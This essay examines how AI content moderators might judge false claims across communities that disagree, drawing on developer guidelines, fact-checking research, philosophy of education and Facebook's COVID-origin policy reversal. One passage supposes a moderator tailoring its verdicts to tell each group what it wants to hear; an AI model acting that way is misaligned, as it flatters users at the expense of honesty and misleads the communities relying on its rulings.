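# How AI moderators should judge false claims in communities that disagree

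## What an AI moderator is asked to decide

Content moderation means deciding what happens to posts on a social platform, forum or group chat. For most of the internet's history people did this, some as paid staff with a company rulebook and some as volunteers in their own groups. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of it. An AI moderator is a language model that judges users' posts and acts on them, or advises people who do. The operator is the platform or community owner who deploys the model and writes its instructions.

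A moderator can usually recognise spam or a threat from the post itself. False claims are harder to judge because that takes knowledge of the world outside the post, and the people arguing about a claim may disagree about the facts. Some claims are plainly false, others are still unresolved, and some disputes are about values, which evidence can't settle. A model that serves communities with conflicting beliefs has to tell these cases apart without introducing a political bias of its own.

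### The jobs

An AI moderator's bluntest option is to remove a post. It can also label the post, for example with a warning that it lacks context, or down-rank it, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Authors often don't notice down-ranking, so they rarely contest it.

Other jobs involve writing. A model can draft a context note, a few sentences with links that appear beneath a post. X, formerly Twitter, has let language models draft these notes since 2025, though human raters still decide which ones the public sees. A model can also answer a user who asks "is this true?" On X, people ask Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging it in a reply, and everyone who reads the thread sees the answer.

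In its written tasks, an AI moderator can express doubt, for example by replying that a claim is half right or that nobody knows yet. It can't do this when deciding whether to delete a post. A model that is 60 percent confident that a claim is false must still either delete the post or leave it up.

These jobs have arrived while platforms are reconsidering who should judge truth. Facebook began working with outside fact-checking organisations in December 2016. When a checker rated a post false, Facebook attached a warning and cut the post's reach. In January 2021 Twitter began piloting Birdwatch, which became Community Notes the following year. Users write and rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only once a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree, gives it "helpful" status. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's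 parent company, would replace its fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. He accused the checkers of political bias, which they denied. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing notes in that region too and was suggesting that its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. AI moderators will probably have fewer professional verdicts to match posts against, and will more often have to rely on a crowd or on their own reading of the evidence.

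### Four posts

Suppose that one operator runs a platform with thousands of groups, and that users report these four posts as false on the same day:

- "voting has been moved to Wednesday"
- "the measles vaccine causes autism"
- "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory"
- "abortion is murder"

None of the four posts is longer than six words or cites a source. The first appears in a town's local group just before an election, the second in a forum for new parents, and the third in a group that argues about science policy. The fourth appears both in a church group, where nearly every member agrees with it, and in a student group, where hardly anyone does. In each case, some users want the post removed, and others would take its removal as proof that the platform is against them. Leaving a post up is also a decision, since other users may read it as approval, or at least as a sign that nobody found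 anything wrong.

### One model, many communities

A volunteer who moderates the parents' forum is usually a parent, and knows which members like to joke, which quarrels are long-running, and what a phrase means to the group. Members can argue with the volunteer and, in many groups, replace them. A model is not a member of the group. It is given the post, perhaps the thread around it, and the operator's instructions.

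Being an outsider gives a model some advantages over a volunteer, who may share the group's false beliefs or go easy on friends. But a model's mistakes affect more than one group, unlike most of a volunteer's.

Suppose 1,000 groups each have their own volunteer moderator, and each volunteer has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a particular claim. If the volunteers err independently, about 100 groups will get a wrong ruling, and people who move between groups will notice that the rulings differ. If one model with the same error rate moderates all 1,000 groups, there is a 90 percent chance that no group gets a wrong ruling and a 10 percent chance that every group does, with no different ruling in a neighbouring group to reveal the mistake. The average number of wrong rulings is 100 in both cases. In practice the difference is smaller, because volunteers read the same news and a model's output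 varies with wording and context. But errors that come from one set of training data, and any political lean in the model, will still tend to affect many groups at once.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the response that works best across all of them, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The document gives the example of a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, where most of the people asking are curious or careful and a few may mean harm. The same exercise applies to moderation with little change. A ruling on "the measles vaccine causes autism" is in effect a ruling on that sentence wherever it appears, whether it was written by a frightened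 parent, a campaigner, or someone quoting it to argue against it.

The same document's cautions about when Claude should act on its own judgment also apply well to a moderator. Askell and colleagues point out that the model often has limited context, cannot always verify what people tell it, and may be the target of deliberate deception, and that its errors can compound or repeat across conversations. A moderator faces these problems daily. For example, fifty users who report a post at the same moment may be fifty worried readers or one organised campaign, and the reports look much alike in either case.

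### The two errors

An AI moderator can go wrong by letting a plain falsehood stand. If "voting has been moved to Wednesday" is false and stays up overnight, some people will miss the election, and a later correction will come too late for them to vote. The moderator can also go wrong by treating a true post or a legitimate view as false, which is called a false positive. False positives include rulings on posts that never made a factual claim.

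Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, because both depend on where the operator sets the threshold for action. A model's judgment is usually a degree of confidence that a post is false, and the operator has to choose how much confidence is enough to act on. Imagine a platform with a million posts a day, of which 1 percent are false (this share is the base rate). Suppose that with a low threshold, the moderator catches 90 percent of the false posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It then catches 9,000 false posts and misses 1,000, but it also flags 19,800 legitimate posts, which make up more than two thirds of all the posts it flags. After receiving many appeals, the operator raises the threshold. Wrongful flags drop to 0.2 percent, or 1,980 posts, but the moderator now catches only 60 percent of the false posts and misses 4,000.

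These figures are invented, but any operator faces this kind of trade-off. A better model can reduce both errors, but with a given model, the operator can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Accuracy alone isn't enough to make that choice, because the operator also has to consider how bad each error is. A wrong election date does its damage within a day, while the harm from wrongly silencing a group builds more slowly, as its members conclude that the moderator is an opponent and stop believing it even when it is right.

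Someone whose post is wrongly removed knows about it and can appeal, but someone misled by a false post that stayed up may never find out. An operator who adjusts the threshold for removal in response to appeals will therefore tend to become more lenient, while one who adjusts it after each embarrassing viral hoax will become stricter. Either operator may not notice how often the opposite error is happening.

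### What developers ask of their models

Operators write the instructions for a particular deployment, but developers have already trained defaults into the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish what they want those defaults to be. Both companies write mainly about a model in conversation with a user, and neither of the passages below is a moderation policy. But the defaults govern what a model does with a contested claim when the operator's instructions don't cover it.

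Askell and colleagues rightly want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy on political and social topics. Claude should generally avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Two other requests bear on false claims. Claude should stay factually accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive subjects, and try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". An operator can turn off this balance, for instance to give students one-sided material for debate practice.

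OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), sorts questions by kind in a section titled "Assume an objective point of view" (October 2025 text). For a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". For a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, though it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When a topic has several sides, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". When no valid opposing view exists, it should answer directly, without "false neutrality", blanket condemnation or an attempt to persuade the user.

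OpenAI has since revised the document, including an update on August 18, 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Such premises come up often in moderation, for example when a user asks why officials moved voting to Wednesday, which assumes that they did. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remains a strong default, as 林 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess at one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and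 found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning in the new version against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

The rule against guessing offers some protection against a moderator that tells a community what it wants to hear. A model placed in the church group could easily infer what its members would like to hear about abortion, and a model in the student group could infer the reverse. Under OpenAI's default, neither should tailor its verdict to that inference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the shift visible. The rule therefore guards against unannounced shifts, but does much less to stop an operator who asks for a slant. In one worked example in the October 2025 text, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent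 of affirmative action, and the model complies.

Neither company explains how a model should tell that consensus is lacking. For a claim such as "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory", Anthropic's guidance calls for several perspectives if empirical consensus is lacking and a plain account of the facts if it isn't. The guidance does not specify whose agreement counts (virologists, intelligence agencies, the public, the members of the group) or how many dissenters it takes to break a consensus. OpenAI's formula has a further difficulty because acceptance and evidence can conflict. A claim may have millions of believers and almost no evidence behind it, and the October 2025 text contains no rule for weighing the two. The appeal to reliable sources also does not help much when the two camps in a dispute disagree about which sources are reliable.

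The worked examples in the October 2025 section don't fill the gap. They are mostly about values, like taxes on the wealthy, or else very easy, like whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. None deals with a factual claim that a large community believes against the evidence. Mowshowitz similarly complains that in many of the examples new to the 2026 version, so many reasons support the same answer that the examples teach little about difficult cases.

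Stray (2025), a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that objectivity is not coherent enough to be a useful standard. Accuracy isn't sufficient either, Stray argues, because a speaker can deceive using only true facts. Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. On a controversial topic, the model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side.

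An operator could measure whether a reply meets Stray's definition by asking people. The definition fits a dispute over taxes well but the shape of the Earth badly. A reply that plainly calls the Earth round may satisfy nearly everyone on one side and few on the other, and the obvious way to even out the percentages is to soften the reply into false balance, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Perhaps some believers in a flat Earth would accept a reply that described their view correctly before rejecting it, since Stray asks only whether people find their perspective fairly included, not whether they agree with the conclusion. But the definition applies to controversial topics, so someone still has to decide which topics those are. At present that depends on the operator's instructions or, where they don't cover the case, on whatever the model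 learned in training.

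## Finding the claim in a post

An AI moderator judges individual statements as true or false, and a post may contain several statements or none. The moderator therefore has to work out what a post asserts before it looks for evidence. If it mistakes a joke for a claim, it can give the wrong ruling even when its research is accurate.

### Kinds of statement

A checkable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "Voting has been moved to Wednesday" is one, because the election office publishes the date. "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory" is another, even if nobody ever finds the evidence that would settle it.

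People who post "Abortion is murder" are usually making a value judgment, that abortion is as wrong as killing a person, even though the sentence is phrased as a factual statement. If a moderator replied that most countries' laws don't define abortion as murder, it would be checking a claim that hardly anyone in the church group or the student group was making.

People often phrase checkable claims as opinions, which makes opinions harder to recognise. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and used a model to sort them by phrasing. About 60 percent were worded as opinions, although every claim in the set had passed an automated test of whether it could be verified. Someone who writes "I think the measles vaccine causes autism" is still making a checkable claim about the vaccine.

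A prediction like "the new tax will ruin this town" is not yet true or false, though a moderator can check the facts behind it, such as the size of the tax. A question asserts nothing directly but may rest on a false assumption. A joke may be literally false without misleading its original readers, but a screenshot of it can mislead people who don't know the author.

Causal claims are the most difficult. Someone who writes "Y happened because of X" is claiming that both events happened and that X caused Y. To test the causal part, a moderator needs some idea of what would have happened without X, which official statistics don't record.

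Fact-checkers also ask whether a claim is check-worthy, meaning important enough to spend time on. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as check-worthy if it affects public welfare, is in dispute, could change behaviour or comes from an influential source. "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM" is checkable but meets none of these criteria. A claim can qualify just by being in dispute, so calling it check-worthy is not evidence that it is false.

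### One post, three statements

Suppose someone writes in a city's local group: "Burglaries here went up 12 percent last year because of the new migrant hostel. The council has to close it." Police recorded 500 burglaries the year before and 560 last year, so the figure is right. But the hostel opened in November. By the end of October, the city already had 60 more burglaries than in the same months of the previous year, which accounts for the whole rise.

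The post contains three statements:

- Burglaries in the city rose 12 percent last year.
- The hostel caused the rise.
- The council should close the hostel.

The figure and the cause can both be checked. The figure is true, but the claimed cause is false because the rise came before the hostel opened. The demand can't be judged true or false. The reason given for it is wrong, but residents may have other reasons, such as the cost, and two people who accept every number here can still disagree about what the council should do. If a moderator marked the whole post "false", it would seem to be ruling on the hostel's future as well.

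The cause would be harder to judge if the hostel had opened in January, because the timing would fit. The moderator would then need to compare the city with similar ones that had no new hostel. Without that comparison, it could say only that nobody has shown that the hostel caused the rise, which is a weaker claim than saying that it didn't.

The moderator should also say that the figure is correct. Correction systems rarely do this, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). It notes that contributors to Community Notes can mark a post "not misleading", but X has no way of showing such notes to users. If a reply to the burglary post says only "this is false", some readers will conclude that burglaries didn't rise, and residents who know about the break-ins will conclude that the moderator is hiding them.

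A single rating such as "half true" doesn't show which parts of a post are true. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) observes that in-between labels like "mostly true" often average over parts of a statement that differ in truth. The average also depends on how finely the moderator splits the post, a problem *DecMetrics* (2025) describes for software that scores texts in this way. The burglary post, with one true figure and one false cause, scores 50 percent. If the moderator splits the figure into "the police recorded burglaries", "burglaries rose" and "the rise was 12 percent", the post scores 75 percent. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) also worried that one-word labels leave out nuance, and some organisations, including Britain's Full Fact, publish verdicts of a sentence or more. A model can easily do the same: "Police figures confirm the 12 percent rise,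 but it happened before the hostel opened in November."

Splitting a post into claims can also change what the author said. A model that knows when the hostel opened might reword the claim about the cause as "some residents blame the hostel", which is true and no longer needs correcting. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts the model to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong, and not to use outside knowledge.

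### The dispute over political facts

Splitting posts in this way answers part of an old objection to fact-checking. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of judging a statement that contains several facts as if it contained one, and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events had happened. They thought both habits came from assuming that facts are unambiguous and so not open to genuine political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will conclude that any politician with a different version of the facts is lying.

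Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalised from anecdotes. Amazeen's own study found fact-checkers highly consistent with one another, but Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) note that it used political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential elections. Amazeen also argued that fact-checking will be needed as long as unambiguous deception continues. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share a political bias, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about disputed causes.

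Uscinski is right that agreement among checkers doesn't prove accuracy. But shared bias is a poor explanation for their agreement when they cite a public record, since people of any party who look up last year's burglaries will find 560. Two of the complaints should become rules for an AI moderator. It should judge the parts of a statement separately and should not give truth verdicts on predictions.

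The complaint about causes is only partly right. When President Trump said "I've stopped six wars", the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim mostly false. A 2025 commentary from AEI, an American think tank, calls this rating a difference of opinion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Trump. That is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but a moderator can still check whether there were six wars and whether the fighting stopped. Some causal claims can also be tested directly. For example, researchers can compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children to see whether the measles vaccine causes autism.

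In a later paper, *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) go further and argue that if a claim were "unambiguously false", nobody would believe it. This doesn't follow. A voter may believe that voting has moved to Wednesday because they haven't seen the official notice, however clear that notice is.

### True facts that mislead

Suppose the author of the burglary post had written only, "Burglaries rose 12 percent in the year the migrant hostel opened." That statement is true, but many readers will conclude that the hostel was to blame.

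The right verdict here is "missing context", which means that a statement is correct but likely to lead readers to a false conclusion that an omitted fact would prevent. "False" would mean that the evidence refutes what the author wrote. If the moderator labels the figure "false", it publishes a false claim itself, and the author can prove it with a screenshot of the police table. A note saying that the hostel opened in November, after the rise, gives readers the fact they need. The author can't correct a figure that is already right, and removing the post would hide a true fact from residents.

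The label "missing context" fits almost any post, since every post leaves something out. An operator could attach it to any true statement that embarrasses its own side. Uscinski and colleagues ask researchers who call information misleading to define the word and show that the information misleads people. A moderator can't run an experiment on every post, but it can write down the false conclusion readers might draw and the fact the post omits, and drop the label if it can't name both.

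Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a similar test for claims that software has extracted from a longer text: missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. If the software shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. Here the moderator's software has removed the context, and the person who wrote the post has done nothing wrong.

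A moderator should split a post into its separate claims before deciding that it is true but misleading. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), a study of hateful posts, gives an example of what it considers truthful information used misleadingly. The post says that Africa is rich in natural resources but that "they only use these resources to make mud huts". The claim about resources is true, but the claim about huts is false, so a "missing context" label would be too lenient for it.

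In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues count misleading but technically true statements and selective emphasis as forms of deception. But these honesty norms cover only Claude's own assertions, so they don't justify penalising a user who picks convenient facts. They do apply to any note Claude writes, so Claude must not answer one cherry-picked figure with another.

### Claims made within a framework

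Suppose someone on a tarot forum writes that the Tower card means sudden upheaval, and someone on a Catholic forum writes that Mary was taken up bodily into heaven. A moderator that demanded evidence for either post would misread it, because the first explains a practice and the second states a doctrine the forum takes as given.

Askell and colleagues give the example of tarot. Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask Claude directly whether it thinks tarot works. The passage is about Claude's answers, but it can also guide how moderators read other people's posts. A claim made within a framework can still be wrong by that framework's standards. For example, "The Catholic Church teaches that Mary is a goddess" is false, and both a Catholic and an atheist could confirm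 this from the Church's published teaching.

The exemption should end where a post makes a testable claim about the world outside the framework. It covers "The cards advise patience" but not "The cards show that your lump is harmless, so cancel the biopsy", because a biopsy could prove the second claim wrong and a reader who believes it could die. Askell and colleagues also call for care with alternative medicine, though mainly to avoid harm and less for the sake of honesty. A moderator has both reasons to act on the biopsy post, because it makes an unsupported medical claim and someone may follow its advice.

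A shared belief is not enough to make a framework. If it were, any group that agreed on a falsehood could claim the same protection as the tarot forum, including a parents' forum where most members think the measles vaccine causes autism. Unlike the tarot forum's members, these parents are making a claim about children's bodies that they expect doctors and other outsiders to accept.

Some sentences can be read as either doctrine or a factual claim. "The Earth is 6,000 years old" may report a church's reading of Genesis or make a claim about geology. If the author cites scripture, the moderator can treat the post as doctrine, and if the author cites geologists, the moderator can check what geologists have found. If the author cites neither and someone asks whether the post is true, the accurate reply is that some churches teach this and that geological evidence puts the Earth's age at about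 4.5 billion years.

### How well models find and split claims

Language models are very good at splitting tidy prose into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, built Claimify, which uses GPT-4o to go through a text sentence by sentence. It discards what nobody could verify, sets aside sentences whose meaning is unclear even in context, and splits the rest into claims. They tested it on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, in which three people had labelled the sentences that contained factual claims. Claimify's choices matched their labels 91.8 percent of the time, and the source text supported 99 percent of the claims it extracted. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a hand check of 410 claims that a model had split from chatbot-style answers found one factual error, plus 13 claims that made no sense without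 the surrounding text.

In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, Chausson and Ross (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the main claims in each batch of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election or the 2022 football World Cup. A human annotator found that the tweet made the claim the model attributed to it in 88 percent of cases for the election and 87 percent for the World Cup. The model's claims at least partly matched only 56 percent of the claims the annotator had listed by hand for the election, and 63 percent for the World Cup. These figures are an imperfect guide to moderation, because the researchers looked for any claim that takes a side, including evaluations such as "Trump is great" that can't be fact-checked.

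Most of the errors came from reading too much into a tweet. For example, the model extracted "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that blamed FIFA, football's governing body, for enabling a situation. It also sometimes took sarcasm literally or treated a quotation as the author's own view. A moderator would make the same mistake with the burglary post if it extracted "migrants are criminals", which the post's author may believe but didn't write. Chausson and Ross found that every extracted claim appeared in at least one tweet in its batch. That is good enough for researchers mapping a debate, but a moderator judging a user's post needs the claim to be in that particular post.

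People also find implied meaning difficult. In one test in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), agreement among human annotators was 83 percent when they classified the basic relations in a short text, but 65 percent when they reviewed corrected inferences about what it implied.

Models have done worse at deciding which claims are worth checking. Hyben and colleagues tested 15 language models that had not been trained for this task on a set in which half the examples were check-worthy, and the models scored between 48 and 79 percent. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best. Two much smaller models that the researchers trained for the task scored 92 percent overall, with about 97 percent on formal text and 87 percent on informal text. The formal score may overstate their ability, because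 the formal examples that were not worth checking came from Wikipedia and the trained models could have learned to recognise its style.

Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models sort claims from a white supremacist forum into check-worthy, factual but unimportant, and non-factual. The best model agreed with a human annotator on about 59 percent of them, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Part of the problem is probably that check-worthiness depends on what is important, and people disagree about that too. An AI moderator can avoid some of this difficulty by starting from the posts that users report or ask about, though organised reporting can distort that selection.

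Claimify sets aside sentences it can't interpret. This is a sensible default for unclear posts, especially when the moderator can remove content, but people who are vague on purpose will often escape a verdict. A moderator that can reply could instead ask the author, "Do you mean that the hostel caused the rise?"

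## Telling a settled falsehood from an open question

After a moderator finds a checkable claim in a post, it must decide whether the evidence settles that claim, and developers don't explain how in their guidance. Schools have had the same problem for much longer. A biology teacher tells pupils that evolution happened, while a politics teacher may present the arguments about abortion without endorsing any. Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher endorses an answer and "nondirective" when the teacher stays neutral, and they have long debated which questions should be taught each way. Their debate has produced three tests that a moderator could use.

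### Three tests

Under the behavioural test, a matter is controversial if people disagree about it. This test is attractive for an AI moderator because an operator can measure disagreement with a survey, and the model doesn't have to rule on what is true in communities that never chose it to do so.

But the test doesn't specify how much disagreement is enough. A small number of people deny that the Holocaust happened, and if their denial counts, one of the best-documented events in history becomes controversial. A higher threshold helps only until a determined group reaches it. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a plan, leaked in 1998, by people from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups. They proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate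 science. Under the behavioural test, such a campaign could make a finding controversial without producing any new evidence against it. The test can also miss a controversy when every member of a forum believes the same falsehood, because a moderator that looks only at that forum will find no disagreement.

The epistemic test, which R. F. Dearden proposed in 1981, counts a matter as controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. This depends on the evidence and the standards for judging it that are available at the time, not on how many people hold each view. Michael Hand published the best-known defence of the test in 2008 and answered critics in *Revisited* (2025). The argument for the test is that a teacher who presents a settled matter as open misleads pupils about the evidence. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's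 main arguments but keeps the test for "momentous propositions", roughly those that matter a good deal to people's lives. A moderator could adopt a similar limit, since it doesn't need to rule on which of two fishing clubs is older.

The main objection to the epistemic test is that someone has to judge the evidence. On a platform, that will be the operator or the model, either of which may have a political lean, and both sides in a dispute usually think reason supports them. This is a drawback, but the behavioural test also needs a judge, because someone has to decide whose disagreement counts and how much of it is enough. Under the epistemic test, the judge can at least show others the studies behind the decision.

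Under the political test, a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal state, such as the equal rights of citizens, don't settle it. Its supporters think that a state shouldn't impose an answer that reasonable citizens could reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this tradition treats disagreement among such citizens as a normal result of people reasoning under fairly good conditions. The test rightly classifies "abortion is murder" as controversial, and it also explains why a teacher may say that slavery is wrong. But it can't decide factual questions, because civic values don't establish the date of an election or the causes of autism.

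### Rawls on uncontroversial science

John Rawls, the American philosopher behind much of this tradition, held that citizens debating basic questions of justice may rely on the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Badano and Bonotti quote this line in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* and add that philosophers in this tradition have mostly taken for granted that scientific reasons are acceptable in public argument.

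Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, object that Rawls never explains when science counts as uncontroversial, or why public argument should exclude controversial science. A moderator's ruling depends on what "not controversial" means. If it means that the relevant scientists agree, Rawls's rule is close to the epistemic test. If it means that citizens agree, opponents of vaccination can disqualify the vaccine studies just by rejecting them, so the rule has the same weakness as the behavioural test.

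In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) criticises the wider idea that schools should apply the epistemic test only within limits that politically reasonable citizens accept. Tillson argues that this idea either has absurd consequences or forces its supporters to undermine their own theory. One can imagine, for example, that a school might have to stop teaching as fact that germs cause disease if enough otherwise reasonable citizens came to doubt it.

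Rawls also intended the rule for a narrower setting than an online forum. *Public Reason Revisited* applies public reason to officials and candidates for office when they deal with fundamental political questions, but not to the "background culture", which includes churches, universities and clubs. Members of an online group belong to that culture and may argue from any belief they like. Although a moderator isn't a public official, it has power over people who disagree with one another, so it is fair to ask it for better grounds than the members need.

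A moderator should use the epistemic test for factual claims and something like the political test for value disputes. The behavioural test identifies contested claims, meaning those on which communities disagree. Knowing that a claim is contested helps a moderator decide how much explanation a verdict will need, but the disagreement doesn't bear on whether the claim is true.

### False balance

A moderator that applies the behavioural test to facts will produce false balance. The best-known evidence comes from newspapers. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 news stories about global warming that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* published between 1988 and 2002, and compared them with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

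Of the 340 stories that covered whether people were contributing to global warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the scientific discussion. About 6 percent presented only the human contribution, and about 6 percent emphasised doubts about it.

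In 1988 and 1989 most of the stories had emphasised the human contribution. In 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment report, newspapers began to present the matter as evenly divided, even though scientists were becoming more confident about it. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this shift to the growing politicisation of the subject and to a small group of sceptics who had become skilled at reaching the press. Mooney, in *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, reported that a later study by Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely stopped balancing their coverage in this way by 2005 and 2006.

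Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier researchers who thought that journalists use balance as a substitute for checking scientific claims, because they have neither the time nor the expertise to check them. They don't accuse the reporters of taking sides. There is less justification for a language model to skip checking, since it can read a dozen studies far faster than a reporter can. But a developer that trains a model to seem fair to everyone may also teach it to give both sides equal weight, and a user who sees a neat paragraph for each side can't tell whether the model checked anything.

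The study also shows how a critic of false balance can go too far. Boykoff and Boykoff looked separately at 367 stories about what governments should do, and found that 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because scientists and international bodies had called for immediate, mandatory action. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) accepts that the press had a false balance problem, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done.

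The blogger is right. Scientists can estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions, but whether the cut justifies the harm to a coal town depends partly on values. A moderator that followed Boykoff and Boykoff on this point would treat someone who opposes the tax like someone who denies global warming.

### Evidence and agreement

A moderator therefore has to ask separately whether the evidence settles a claim and whether people with different views agree about it. The table below combines the two answers and lists value disputes in a separate row.

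| | People of differing views agree | Communities disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence refutes the claim** | Obvious falsehood: "voting has been moved to Wednesday" | Disputed falsehood: "the measles vaccine causes autism" |
| **Evidence doesn't settle the claim** | Open question that few people fight over: "there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa" | Open question that is also contested: "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory" |
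| **Evidence alone can't settle the matter** | Shared value: "slavery is wrong" | Value dispute: "abortion is murder" |

The vaccine post and the laboratory post are both in the right-hand column and differ only in the evidence. Both have angry supporters and angry opponents, and both have become tied to political identity, so they will seem alike to a moderator that looks only at the arguments in the replies.

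A claim can change columns quickly. If a popular candidate repeated the rumour about Wednesday and accused the election office of lying, half the town might believe it by evening. An obvious falsehood would then have become a disputed one, though the date of the election would not have changed. A claim should move between the factual rows only when there is new evidence or a better reading of the old evidence.

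A moderator that surveyed only the church group or only the student group would find almost no dispute about the abortion post. It has to look across groups to see the dispute.

Emily Robertson, a philosopher of education, classifies controversies in a way that helps to fill in the table. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, Robertson separates disagreements between experts and a large part of the public from disagreements solely among experts. A controversy is fullest when experts disagree, the public is emotionally invested, and the outcome matters to everyone. The measles vaccine dispute is mainly between experts and part of the public. The origin of COVID-19 is closer to a full controversy, although the evidence below shows that the relevant scientists are less divided than the public argument suggests.

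### The claim that Facebook stopped removing

On February 8, 2021, Facebook added claims from two of these disputes to the list of false claims it would remove from Facebook and Instagram. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook kept updating, lists among the additions the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" and the claim that vaccines cause autism. Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, and it warned that it might remove whole groups that kept sharing such claims.

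On May 26, Facebook stopped removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. It did not announce any change to the vaccine rule. Earlier that month, a group of scientists had said in a letter in *Science* that the laboratory theory needed to be taken seriously (Doucleff, *New Analysis Reveals Fresh Clues About The Origins Of COVID-19*, 2021). The reversal came as President Biden ordered an inquiry into the origin (Reuters, *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'*, 2021).

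The letter and the inquiry showed that informed people considered the question open, though neither was evidence that the virus came from a laboratory. Nothing suggests that the question had been any less open in February, so Facebook's mistake was the original ban, and the reversal corrected it. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who signed the letter, went on to study the early cases and had moved away from the laboratory theory by July. People can take a claim seriously, test it and then reject it, but this is harder to do in public if a platform is deleting the claim.

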